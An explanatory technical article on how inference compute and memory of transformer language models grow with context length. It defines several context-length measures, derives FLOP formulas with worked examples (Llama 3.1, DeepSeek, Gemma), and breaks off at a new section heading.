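# Measuring the inference compute of long-context models: maximum window, attention span and effective context length

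## What do context length and inference compute mean?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the pieces before it. Its context is the text it can draw on at a given moment: the user's question, any attached documents, the earlier conversation and whatever part of the answer it has already written. Inference means running a model after it has been trained, and inference compute is the amount of computation this takes. Each further word generally takes more computation to produce when the context is longer. How much more depends on the model's design and on which quantities one measures, because people use "context length" for at least five different quantities and "compute" for about as many.

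### Tokens, layers and parameters

Models read and write text in tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, so two documents with the same word count can take up different amounts of context, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models descend from the Transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for machine translation. Each Transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to pick the next token.

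The original Transformer used stacks of six layers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, which anyone can download, has 60 layers and 30.7 billion parameters, according to its model card. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed when the model runs. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplying vectors by these weights.

Gemma 4 31B uses practically all of its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead splits its feed-forward part into many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. Gemma 4 26B A4B, from the same family, has 128 experts and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that all tokens share. Of its 25.2 billion parameters, 3.8 billion are active, meaning that they process any one token. The much larger *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 104 billion active parameters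 out of 2.8 trillion. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the number of active parameters, but the memory that the weights fill depends on the total, because different tokens need different experts.

### How one token uses the context

When a new token reaches an attention layer, the layer multiplies its vector by three sets of weights and obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Every earlier token already has a key and a value in that layer. The layer compares the new query with each key by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. It then rescales these scores and turns them into positive weights that sum to one, a step called softmax, and uses the weights to average the values. For a query $q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, with keys of $d_k$ numbers each, Vaswani and colleagues' rule amounts to

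$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

In a small example, each key has two numbers and the new token attends to three earlier tokens, leaving out its own key for simplicity. If the query is (2, 0) and the keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the scores are 2, 0 and 2. Dividing by the square root of two and applying softmax gives weights of 0.446, 0.108 and 0.446. If the values were the single numbers 10, 50 and 30, the layer would output about 23. The middle token's weight is only about a tenth, but the layer does as much arithmetic for it as for the others, because it must compare the query with the key to find the weight.

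Real layers run several copies of this procedure in parallel, called heads, each with different weights. The original Transformer had eight heads per layer.

In models that generate text, a token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. Its keys and values therefore don't change when more text arrives, so the machine can store them in a KV cache. Without this cache, the machine would have to process the entire text again for each new token, as *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains.

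With the cache, a request runs in two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole input, many tokens at once, and fills the cache. In decoding, it produces the output one token at a time. Each decoding step sends the latest token through all the layers, reads the cache and appends one key and one value per head in each layer. A request with 1,000 tokens of input and 200 of output has one prefill followed by about 200 decoding steps. A token's position is the number of tokens before it in the context, so the positions in this request run from zero to almost 1,200.

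### What "compute" can refer to

In the strict sense, compute is a count of arithmetic operations. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Using a weight once takes one multiplication and one addition, so a block of N weights costs 2N FLOPs per token, as *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for writing code, sets out. Comparing a query with a key of 128 numbers costs about 256 FLOPs by the same reasoning. Part of a token's total is therefore fixed by the weights and part grows with the context, a split that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) put into a formula. (FLOPs per second, the figure on a chip's data sheet, is a speed and not an amount.)

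Memory use is a different quantity, measured in bytes. Li, Wang and Chen (2026) calculate in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* that a 70-billion-parameter model built like Meta's Llama 3.1 needs about 40 GiB of cache for a single input of 128K tokens. That is half the memory of an H100, a widely used AI chip, and doesn't include the model's weights.

Memory traffic is the number of bytes that move between memory and the arithmetic units. During generation it grows much faster than the cache, because each decoding step reads the cache again. If the same request generates 32K tokens, the cache grows by only a quarter, to about 50 GiB, but Li and colleagues calculate that the machine reads roughly 1.4 to 1.6 petabytes, about 30,000 times the cache's final size.

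Operators pay for chip time. *Inference economics of language models*, from Epoch AI, divides it into time for arithmetic, time for reading and writing memory, time for sending data between chips, and fixed delays that do not depend on the amount of data. Which of these dominates depends largely on the phase. *How To Scale Your Model* puts the point at which arithmetic and memory reads take equal time on one Google chip, the TPU v5e, at about 240 FLOPs per byte read. Prefill easily exceeds this because the chip uses each weight it reads for hundreds or thousands of input tokens. Attention during decoding performs only about one FLOP per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that serving more requests together does not help attention, because each request has its own cache.

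Two models can therefore need the same FLOPs but different amounts of time. The textbook's example is LLaMA 2-13B on eight TPU v5e chips, with eight requests of 8,192 tokens each. One decoding step takes at least 12.13 milliseconds. If groups of five heads share their keys and values, the cache shrinks to a fifth of its size and the minimum falls to 5.60 milliseconds. The number of parameters is held constant and every head still compares its query with just as many keys, so the difference comes entirely from memory traffic. Both times are theoretical lower bounds.

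Energy use depends on both arithmetic and memory traffic, which is why *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) tries formulas that assign separate values in joules to FLOPs and memory operations. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that decoding used nearly all the energy, even though prefill is the phase with the heavy arithmetic. That result reflects requests with hundreds of decoding steps. A request to read a long report and answer "yes" or "no" would presumably use most of its energy in prefill.

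*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) compared FLOPs with measured energy for models performing two programming tasks. The two measures rose together for predicting security flaws but showed no correlation for detecting duplicate code. This is partly because the method computes FLOPs for an input of maximum length, which can overstate the compute used on real inputs that are far shorter.

### Five lengths in a four-layer model

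The maximum context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can handle in one request, counting both input and output. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* it is 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. Any reasoning that a model writes out before its answer also counts toward the window, according to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*.

The window is the maximum number of tokens a request can reach, and the position is the number a particular request has reached so far. The attention span is the number of past entries that one layer processes for one new token, where an entry is the key and value of one token in that layer. The memory retained is the number of entries that the machine still stores. The effective context length is the longest input at which the model still passes a stated performance test.

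A toy model shows how these differ. It has four layers and accepts at most 1,000 tokens. Layers 1, 2 and 3 process only the 20 most recent tokens (a sliding window), and layer 4 processes all earlier tokens. Suppose the model answers 90% of a set of test questions correctly for texts of up to 200 tokens and fewer for longer texts, and that 90% is the pass mark. A user sends 380 tokens, and the model has written 21 tokens in reply so far. The last of these enters the layers with 400 tokens before it.

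| Quantity | Value in the toy model | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum context window | 1,000 tokens | The developer's limit |
| Position | 400 tokens | The request |
| Attention span | 20, 20, 20 and 400 entries | The layer's design and the position |
| Memory retained | 460 entries, or 1,600 | The layer's design and the serving software |
| Effective context length | 200 tokens | Training, and the choice of test and pass mark |

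If each entry takes the same compute in every layer, the mean attention span here is 460 entries divided by four layers, or 115. At position 800 it would be 215, because only layer 4 would process more entries. At position 15 all four layers would have a span of 15, and the sliding windows would make no difference.

Raising the developer's limit from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens would not add any operations to this request. Similarly, Raschka points out that a real model with a maximum of 128K tokens does not perform the computation for 128K tokens when the request contains 2K.

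The table gives two values for memory retained because software can either discard or keep entries that have dropped out of a sliding window. If it keeps them, it stores 400 entries for each of the four layers, or 1,600 in total, but still processes only 460 of them.

Unlike the other two lengths, the effective length does not affect the number of operations. At position 400, the toy model is well past the point where its answers are reliable, but layer 4 still processes all 400 entries. Further training might raise the effective length to 800 without changing the number of operations, because the new weights would be used in the same multiplications as the old ones.

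A layer with a short span can still receive information from older text indirectly. Layer 1 has already mixed information from 20 tokens further back into the vectors that layer 2 receives, so information can travel up to 60 tokens through the three windowed layers. Vaswani and colleagues considered limiting attention to a neighbourhood in this way, and noted that distant tokens could then influence each other only through a longer chain of steps.

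Gemma 4 31B is built much like the toy example, with a maximum window of 256K tokens. According to *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026), 50 of its 60 layers have a sliding window of 1,024 tokens and the other 10 attend to the full context. At position 100,000, the windowed layers together process 51,200 cache entries and the full-attention layers process one million. If all 60 layers used full attention, the total would be six million.

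The same paper shows that memory use can vary while the attention span stays fixed. Gemma's ten full-access layers derive their keys and values from the same numbers, but the authors found no existing serving software that stores those numbers only once. Their method needs 640 numbers per head and token, compared with 1,024 for separate keys and values.

Gemma 4 31B averages 66.4% on a test of finding eight hidden items in a text of 128K tokens. The 26B version has the same maximum window but scores 44.1%. Whether 128K tokens falls within either model's effective length depends on the score required to pass.

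These quantities differ more in newer designs because some layers select which entries to process and others, including 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, compress earlier context into a fixed-size memory.

A reporting rule or an outsider's estimate usually needs a single figure for context, but the candidates can differ by orders of magnitude. Gemma's maximum window is about 250 times the attention span of most of its layers, and a 2,000-token request uses less than 1/500 of GPT-6 Astra's window. Using the maximum window where a calculation calls for the span or the position overstates the context-dependent part of the compute by similar factors.

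## What does one token cost as the context grows?

In a dense-attention model, every layer processes all earlier tokens for each new one, so the attention span equals the position. The compute for one token is then roughly

$$C(t) \approx 2N + 4Lwt,$$

where $C(t)$ is the number of FLOPs for a token at position $t$, $N$ is the number of active parameters and $L$ is the number of layers. The attention width $w$ is the number of heads multiplied by the size of each head's query vector. The first term stays the same throughout a request, and the second grows by an equal amount with every token. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context LLMs*, use this formula to look for cheaper model designs, and Epoch AI uses it to estimate the cost of serving existing models. Sliding windows and sparse attention shrink the second term by making the span shorter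 than $t$ in some layers.

### Where the 2 and the 4 come from

The factor of 2 counts one multiplication and one addition for each weight, although a few weights need neither. The model gets a token's first vector by looking up a row in the embedding table, so Chen and colleagues count zero FLOPs for that table. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the table holds only one or two percent of them, so using the full parameter count adds little error.

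The 4 comes from two operations that a head performs on each past token, each of which takes two FLOPs per number. The head compares the new query with the token's key, then multiplies the token's value by its softmax weight and adds the result to a running total. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, one head uses 512 FLOPs per past token. Every head in every layer does this for every past token, which accounts for the other factors.

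The formula leaves out softmax. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, counts three softmax operations per head for each past token, which is about 0.6% of the 512 operations already counted. A token also attends to itself, so the exact number of entries is $t+1$, but the difference hardly matters beyond the first few tokens.

An input token and an output token at the same position need the same number of FLOPs, although the time they take can differ greatly because of memory traffic.

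### A worked example: Llama 3.1 70B

Llama 3.1 70B is a convenient test case because it uses dense attention throughout and Meta has published its dimensions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 80 layers, a model width of 8,192 (the length of each token's vector), 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives a head size of 128 and a maximum window of 128K (131,072) tokens. The attention width is the number of query heads times the head size, or 8,192, which equals the model width, as in many models.

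Singh adds up the weight matrices of Llama 3 70B, which has the same dimensions, and gets 70.55 billion parameters. The weights therefore require about 141 billion FLOPs per token. Attention adds 4 × 80 × 8,192, or about 2.6 million FLOPs, for each past token.

| Position | Weights (billion FLOPs) | Attention (billion FLOPs) | Total | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 141 | 2.6 | 144 | 2% |
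| 10,000 | 141 | 26 | 167 | 16% |
| 53,800 | 141 | 141 | 282 | 50% |
| 131,072 | 141 | 344 | 485 | 71% |

From about position 54,000, attention takes more FLOPs per token than multiplying by the model's weights. A token at the end of the window takes about 4.85 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, 3.4 times as many as the first token of the request.

The table also shows how much the formula overestimates compute when the maximum window is used in place of the token's position. A token at position 2,000 takes 146 billion FLOPs, but using the window gives 485 billion, more than three times the correct figure. The error is smaller than the ratio between the two lengths, about 65, because the compute for the weights does not depend on length.

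### Why prefill grows with the square of the input

An input of $n$ tokens fills the positions from zero to $n-1$, so the average position is about $n/2$. Adding up the cost of all $n$ tokens gives

$$C_{\text{prefill}} \approx 2Nn + 2Lwn^2.$$

If the input doubles in length, the compute spent on the weights doubles. The compute spent on attention quadruples, because there are twice as many tokens and each has on average twice as many tokens before it. An input of 1,000 tokens contains about 500,000 pairs of a token and an earlier one, and an input of 2,000 tokens contains about two million.

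The squared term adds little compute when the input is short. For Llama 3.1 70B, going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens multiplies the prefill compute by 2.02, barely more than double. Singh puts the prefill of 128,000 tokens at 3.94 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, 55% of it for attention, and doubling that input would multiply the compute by 3.1. Over a whole input, attention starts to use more compute than the weights at about 108,000 tokens. That is twice the crossover for a single token, because early tokens have less context to attend to and so lower the average.

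A passage therefore takes more compute to process when it comes late in a long text. In one of Singh's examples, a model has already cached 96,000 tokens and has to process 32,000 new ones. This takes 1.39 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, compared with 0.58 × 10¹⁶ if the same 32,000 tokens came at the beginning. The paper's main text leaves out the new tokens' attention to the old ones and estimates a processing time of 8.4 seconds on Nvidia's H100 chip, but an appendix with the full count corrects this to 20.0 seconds.

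### Kaplan's condition for ignoring the context

Jared Kaplan and colleagues published an earlier version of the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. It has a 2 in the place of the 4:

$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2N + 2Ln_{\text{ctx}}d_{\text{model}}.$$

Here $n_{\text{ctx}}$ is the length of the whole context and $d_{\text{model}}$ is the model width, which they take to equal the attention width. The two versions agree on average, because the mean position across a full context is $n_{\text{ctx}}/2$, which turns the coefficient of 4 into 2. Chen and colleagues make the same substitution to get from the compute for one token to the compute for training on texts of a fixed length. For the last token in the context, however, Kaplan's version gives only half the attention compute.

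The paper then compares the two terms. A standard Transformer layer of that time had about $12\,d_{\text{model}}^2$ weights, four twelfths of them in the attention part and eight in the feed-forward part. The weights of all layers therefore cost $24Ld_{\text{model}}^2$ FLOPs per token. Dividing the attention term by this gives

$$\frac{2Ln_{\text{ctx}}d_{\text{model}}}{24Ld_{\text{model}}^2} = \frac{n_{\text{ctx}}}{12\,d_{\text{model}}}.$$

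The number of layers cancels out, leaving only the context length and the width. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that context-dependent compute is a relatively small fraction of the total if the width exceeds one twelfth of the context length. The European Commission now uses the same condition.

At the threshold, where the width is one twelfth of the context, attention uses as much compute as the weights, or half of the total. Its share becomes small only when the width is well above that threshold, as it was for most models in the study. With the study's usual context of 1,024 tokens, attention adds about 5% to the weights' compute in a model of width 1,600. In the two-layer model of width 128, it adds two thirds, even though 128 exceeds the threshold of about 85.

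For Llama 3.1 70B, the condition gives a limit of 12 × 8,192, or 98,304 tokens. The detailed count above gave 108,000, which is higher because Llama has larger feed-forward blocks than the 2020 standard and because its parameter count includes the lookup table and the output layer. The rule of thumb is about 10% too low for a model released four years later. The full window of 131,072 tokens exceeds both limits. Averaged over that window, attention takes 22% more compute than the weights, and for the last token it takes 2.4 times as much as the weights.

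### When memory traffic sets the cost

For each token, Llama 3.1 70B stores a key and a value of 128 numbers for each of its 8 key-value heads in each of its 80 layers. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number this makes

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}.$$

A full window of 131,072 tokens takes about 43 GB (40 GiB), which matches the figure Li and colleagues calculated. The weights take another 141 GB.

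To generate one more token at the end of that window, the chips must read all 184 GB and perform 4.85 × 10¹¹ FLOPs. According to the specifications that Singh uses, an H100 can read 3.35 terabytes and perform 989.5 trillion FLOPs per second. The reading would keep one such chip busy for about 55 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for half a millisecond. (One H100 has only 80 GB of memory, so several would have to share the work, but this shortens both times alike.)

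An H100 can perform about 295 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, but the decoding step just described performs only 2.6 per byte. Requests served together can share one read of the weights, but each needs its own cache read. Singh shows that at 128,000 tokens, the ratio for this model stays below 11.3 FLOPs per byte however many requests are served together.

The cache comes to dominate memory traffic at a different context length from the one at which attention dominates the arithmetic. Singh calculates that, for a request running alone, reading the cache overtakes reading the weights at about 427,000 tokens, far beyond the model's window. This is eight times the crossover for arithmetic, because eight query heads share each stored key and value. With 32 requests at once, the memory crossover falls to 13,400 tokens.

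Arithmetic, by contrast, limits the speed of prefill. Singh estimates that 128,000 tokens take 56.9 seconds of one H100's time if the chip reaches 70% of its peak speed, or about 0.44 milliseconds per token. The next output token would take 54 milliseconds if the request ran alone, about 120 times as long as the average input token. These figures are calculated from data sheets, not measured, and the decoding time assumes that memory runs at its full rated speed. But the gap would remain large even if efficiency were half of what is assumed.

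### Sharing keys and values between heads

In *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019), Noam Shazeer identified the reloading of keys and values as the limit on decoding speed. He proposed multi-query attention, which keeps all the query heads but has them share one key and one value per token. This shrinks the cache by a factor equal to the number of heads but lowers quality somewhat.

Grouped-query attention is a compromise between giving each head its own key and value and sharing one pair across all heads. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) divided the heads into groups and gave each group one key and one value. To test this, they converted T5 XXL, a Google model with separate keys and values for every head, by averaging the weights that produce keys and values within each group, then training for another 5% of the original number of steps. Time is per sample and chip, and quality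 is the average score on seven summarization, translation and question-answering datasets.

| Version of T5 XXL | Time (seconds) | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for each head | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| Eight groups | 0.28 | 47.1 |
| One key and value for all heads | 0.24 | 46.6 |

With eight groups, the model ran more than five times as fast with almost no loss in quality. The inputs were at most 2,048 tokens, which is short by present standards, and T5, unlike Llama, processes its input in a separate part of the network. Ainslie and colleagues expected a larger advantage in models like Llama. Grouped-query attention is now the default in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. Without grouped-query attention, the cache of Llama 3.1 70B would take about 344 GB at the full context window.

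But the attention term in the FLOP formula doesn't change. As *Grouped Query Experts* (2026) points out, the model still evaluates every query head for every token. An estimate based on FLOPs would therefore miss nearly all of the speed-up that Ainslie and colleagues measured.

To reduce the arithmetic, a model needs fewer query heads. Designers usually choose the number of heads so that the attention width equals the model width, but Chen and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary. They trained a series of small models with different numbers of heads and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a model like Llama 3.2 1B used mostly at 128K tokens, they found that fewer heads and more parameters could give the same loss with almost 50% less compute and memory. The extra parameters increase the compute and memory that stay fixed as the context grows, while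 having fewer heads reduces the part that grows, so the change helps only when contexts are long.

### Compressing keys and values

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention reduces the cache further but increases the arithmetic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how each layer compresses a token's vector into a much shorter one, the latent, from which other weight matrices can reconstruct the keys and values of all heads. The cache holds only the latent and one small extra key that encodes the token's position.

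In DeepSeek-V3 these have 512 and 64 numbers, or 1,152 bytes per token and layer. Full keys and values for the model's 128 heads would need 65,536 bytes, 57 times as much, according to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026). Over all 61 layers, the cache grows by about 70 KB per token. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) compare this with 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses grouped-query attention. But software that expands the latents and stores the full keys and values needs far more memory, as Raschka notes in *kv cache calculations*.

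To avoid reconstructing 128 keys for each past token at every decoding step, the software folds the reconstruction matrix into the query, so that each head can compare its query directly with the latent. According to Epoch AI, each comparison then involves 512 numbers where an ordinary head would use 128, so attention takes four times as much arithmetic. The attention width in the formula becomes 128 heads × 512 numbers, or 65,536, about nine times DeepSeek-V3's model width of roughly 7,000.

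The following comparison applies the formula to the published dimensions. For DeepSeek-V3, the formula applies to decoding and omits the arithmetic for the small extra key.

| Model | Active parameters | Attention FLOPs per past token | Position where attention overtakes the weights | Cache per token | Attention FLOPs per byte of cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 0.5 million | 31,000 | 131 KB | 4 |
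| Llama 3.1 70B | 71 billion | 2.6 million | 54,000 | 328 KB | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 8.3 million | 98,000 | 516 KB | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 16 million | 4,600 | 70 KB | 228 |

DeepSeek-V3 has the smallest cache of the four, but its attention takes the most compute. Its crossover comes so early because each past token takes six times as many FLOPs as in Llama 3.1 70B, and because the mixture-of-experts design keeps the number of active parameters low. Kaplan's condition fails badly here because it assumes an ordinary attention width and a dense feed-forward part. With a width of about 7,000, it would put the point of equality at a context of about 84,000 tokens, or position 42,000 for a single token.

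DeepSeek-V3's attention performs 228 FLOPs per byte (last column), close to the H100's balance of 295. The extra arithmetic can therefore be worthwhile, because the chip does most of it in time it would otherwise spend waiting for memory.

### Epoch AI's model and the speeds of commercial services

Ege Erdil built Epoch AI's model in 2025 to estimate the full cost of serving a language model. The inputs are the language model's architecture (layers, heads, widths, parameters and active experts), the context length, the number of bytes per weight and the properties of the chip. For the H100, Erdil assumes that services reach 70% of the rated arithmetic speed and 75% of the rated memory bandwidth, and that a chip-hour costs $2. The time for one token is the larger of the arithmetic time and the memory time, plus the time for communication and for starting each operation. A program then varies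 the number of chips and the number of simultaneous requests, and keeps the combinations that give the highest speed at each price.

Erdil compared the results with speeds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had recorded in 2024. A simplified version of the model that omits attention gives a maximum of 966 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B and 234 for Llama 3 70B. The fastest provider on Nvidia chips reached about 400 and 150. Real services should fall below a theoretical maximum, so these figures are compatible with the model but are only weak evidence for it.

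Even with weights stored in 8 bits, the full version could not explain how the leading provider served Llama 3 70B so fast at its price. Epoch AI concluded that the provider must use speculative decoding or something like it. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass, so the weights and the cache are read fewer times. If the large model accepts 80% of the drafted tokens, the time per token falls by up to half and the observed speed becomes possible. This explanation is plausible, but the report also mentions another, that providers may have faster communication software than the full version assumes.

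Erdil made a second adjustment for how much customers will pay for speed. To predict which of the possible combinations a provider would choose, he assumed that a token's value rises with a power of its speed, and had to set that power to about three to match the data. The report describes the model as free of fitted factors, which is fair for the equations of time and cost but not for this prediction.

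There are no observed speeds to compare with the model's predictions at long contexts. The predictions rest on a bound: if $g$ query heads share each key and value, and each number takes $p$ bytes, attention performs at most $2g/p$ FLOPs per byte of cache. Without sharing, this is one FLOP per byte at 16 bits, and an Nvidia chip would use less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity. Leading open models use groups of 4 to 12 heads, which raises the figure, but memory still limits long-context decoding at any number of simultaneous requests. Epoch AI estimates that changing this would take groups of about 100 heads.

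Mistral Large 2 is a dense model with 123 billion parameters, in which each group of 12 query heads shares one key-value head. Its cache takes about 360 KB per token, so at 100,000 tokens the chips read 36 GB of cache for every token they generate. At $2 per chip-hour, that reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens. DeepSeek-V3's cache is about a sixth as large per token, and in Epoch AI's model it is also roughly six times cheaper to serve at this length if speed is not a priority.

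The same model predicts that the chip's arithmetic speed often limits DeepSeek-V3 at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. Speculative decoding contributes to this because it checks several tokens per read of the cache, which multiplies the FLOPs per byte and pushes DeepSeek-V3 past the H100's balance point. A FLOP count is therefore a fair guide to the chip time DeepSeek-V3 needs for long contexts, but for Llama 3.1 70B the size of the cache in bytes is a much better guide.

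## How do newer forms of memory change that cost?

The dense formula charges every layer for all $t$ earlier tokens. Hardly any of the large 2026 models in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of open models, still work that way throughout. Some or all of their layers look back only a short distance, select a limited number of past entries, merge many tokens into one entry, or replace the cache with a summary of fixed size. The compute for one token then becomes a sum over layers,

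$$C(t) \approx 2N + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} c_\ell\, s_\ell(t),$$

where $s_\ell(t)$ is the attention span of layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $c_\ell$ is the number of FLOPs that the layer spends on one entry, usually four times its attention width. If every layer has a span of $t$, this is the dense formula again.

A layer that runs more than once per token is counted each time it runs. Inkling 2 Mini, an open model from November 2026, sends each token through its middle 12 layers three times, so a token makes 48 layer passes through 24 distinct layers. Raschka lists 3.4 billion active parameters for the model but 5.4 billion parameter uses per token. The 5.4 billion figure is the correct one for the formula.

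### Sliding windows

In a layer with a sliding window of $W$ tokens, the span at position $t$ is $t$ until $t$ reaches $W$, and stays at $W$ after that. The layer's memory also stops growing at position $W$ if the serving software discards older entries.

Designers rarely use such layers alone. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on an open model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, very small windows or too few full-attention layers can badly hurt performance, especially on long texts. To prevent this, Xiaomi added a learned term to the softmax that lets a head give little or no weight to the tokens in its window. With this term, its hybrid models matched or beat versions with full attention in every layer.

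*ZGCM-1* (2026) gives the complete configuration of a small current hybrid, a model with 7.39 billion parameters for mathematics and web search. Of its 32 layers, 27 have a window of 128 tokens and five attend to the full context, so the layers together process

$$27 \times 128 + 5t = 3{,}456 + 5t$$

entries at any position past 128. At the end of its maximum window of 256K tokens, that makes 1.3 million entries, compared with 8.4 million if all the layers had full attention. Each entry costs 16,384 FLOPs, because the model has 32 query heads of 128 numbers. Attention therefore overtakes the weights at about position 180,000, where a dense version would reach that point at 28,000. The compute still grows by an equal amount with every token, but the slope is 5/32 of the dense one.

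Memory follows the same pattern. ZGCM-1's full-attention layers add about 20 KB of cache per token at 16 bits per number, while its windowed layers need 14 MB in total, however long the text. Published cache sizes do not always separate the two kinds of layer. Raschka's figure of 350 KiB per token for Xiaomi's larger MiMo-V2.5-Pro counts all 70 layers, although 60 of them have a window of 128 tokens. If entries are the same size in every layer, the cache grows by only 50 KiB per token after the first 128 tokens, so multiplying 350 KiB by a million tokens would overstate its size sevenfold.

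### Sparse attention and its selector

Sparse attention lets a layer reach any earlier token but limits how many it uses at once. In DeepSeek's version, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced, each layer has a small additional component, the indexer or selector. It gives every earlier token $s$ a score,

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s),$$

in which the new token supplies a query $q_{t,j}$ and a weight $w_{t,j}$ for each selector head $j$, and the earlier token supplies a single short key $k_s$. (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.) The layer keeps the 2,048 entries with the highest scores and runs ordinary attention on those alone.

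DeepSeek added the selector to an existing dense model, V3.1-Terminus, instead of training a new one. It first trained only the selector, for 1,000 steps, to predict which tokens the dense attention weighted most heavily. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens.

Past position 2,048, the main attention in each layer has a span of 2,048 tokens. The memory retained doesn't shrink, because a token that isn't selected now may be among the top 2,048 at the next step. The machine has to keep all $t$ entries and also store a selector key for each. A decoding step reads all the selector keys but only the chosen entries, so memory traffic can be much smaller than the cache, whereas in Llama 3.1 70B each step reads the whole cache.

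The selector still has to score every earlier token. If V3.2's selector has 64 heads of 128 numbers, like the one in DeepSeek's next model, each score takes about 16,400 FLOPs. Attending to one entry takes about 262,000 FLOPs (four times the attention width of 65,536, which V3.2 shares with DeepSeek-V3), or 16 times as many. But the number of tokens to score keeps rising, while the number of selected entries stays at 2,048, so the selector needs more arithmetic than attention does from about position 33,000 (16 × 2,048).

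In prefill, with $n$ input tokens and $k$ selected entries, the main attention processes roughly $nk$ pairs, but the selector scores about $n^2/2$.

In *IndexCache*, Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much time this takes in a model with 30 billion parameters and 47 layers. They removed three quarters of the selectors and had each layer that lost one reuse an earlier layer's choice.

| Input length | Prefill time with all selectors | With a quarter of them | Time saved |
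|---|---|---|---|
| 10K tokens | 0.57 s | 0.45 s | 21% |
| 60K tokens | 3.38 s | 2.59 s | 23% |
| 120K tokens | 8.57 s | 5.66 s | 34% |
| 200K tokens | 19.5 s | 10.7 s | 45% |

If every selector takes about the same time, the full set accounted for roughly 12 of the 19.5 seconds at 200K tokens. Decoding at that length sped up from 58 to 86 tokens per second. The model's scores on nine benchmarks hardly changed, because neighbouring layers choose 70 to 100% of the same tokens. The choice of which selectors to keep still mattered, because removing them at regular intervals without retraining made the model worse.

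Other methods speed up the search itself. *AttentionIndex* (2026) describes one that does not score every key, and evaluates it by recall, the fraction of the true top entries that the faster search still finds. *ADIndex* (2026) is also motivated by the selector's compute per generated token, which grows linearly with context length. The number of selected entries, which developers usually publish, is therefore a poor guide to compute at long contexts unless one also knows how the model finds them.

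A short attention span doesn't always reduce arithmetic. When DeepSeek-V3.2 processes a short input, DeepSeek's software runs ordinary attention over all tokens and masks out those the selector did not choose, because this is faster on the chip.

### The two kinds of compressed attention in DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models that shorten the list of entries before selecting from it. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, and V4-Flash has 13 billion.

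Compressed sparse attention stores one cache entry for every four tokens. Each entry is a weighted average, with weights that depend on the tokens and on learned values for their order. The average also includes the four tokens before the entry's own block, so neighbouring entries overlap. A selector then scores the $t/4$ compressed entries, and V4-Pro keeps 1,024 of them.

Heavily compressed attention merges each non-overlapping block of 128 tokens into one entry. This leaves so few entries that the layer attends to all of them without a selector.

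A token can only attend to compressed entries from blocks before its own, so both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, as in a sliding window. This window covers the unfinished block, and nearby tokens tend to matter most for predicting the next token.

Hugging Face's article *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the order of V4-Pro's 61 layers. The first two use heavily compressed attention, and the other 59 alternate between compressed sparse attention and heavily compressed attention, starting with sparse. In total, 30 layers are sparse and 31 are heavily compressed. At position one million, the two kinds of layer work as follows.

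| | Compressed sparse (30 layers) | Heavily compressed (31 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed entries retained per layer | 250,000 | 7,812 |
| Entries that the selector scores | 250,000 | none |
| Entries that the layer attends to | 1,024 + 128 recent tokens | 7,812 + 128 recent tokens |

The main attention processes about 4,600 entries per layer on average, less than half a percent of the position index. The sparse layers have a fixed attention span, so they contribute to the growth only through the selector, whose work grows with $t/4$. In the heavily compressed layers the span itself grows, but only by one entry for every 128 tokens.

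### What the 27% figure compares

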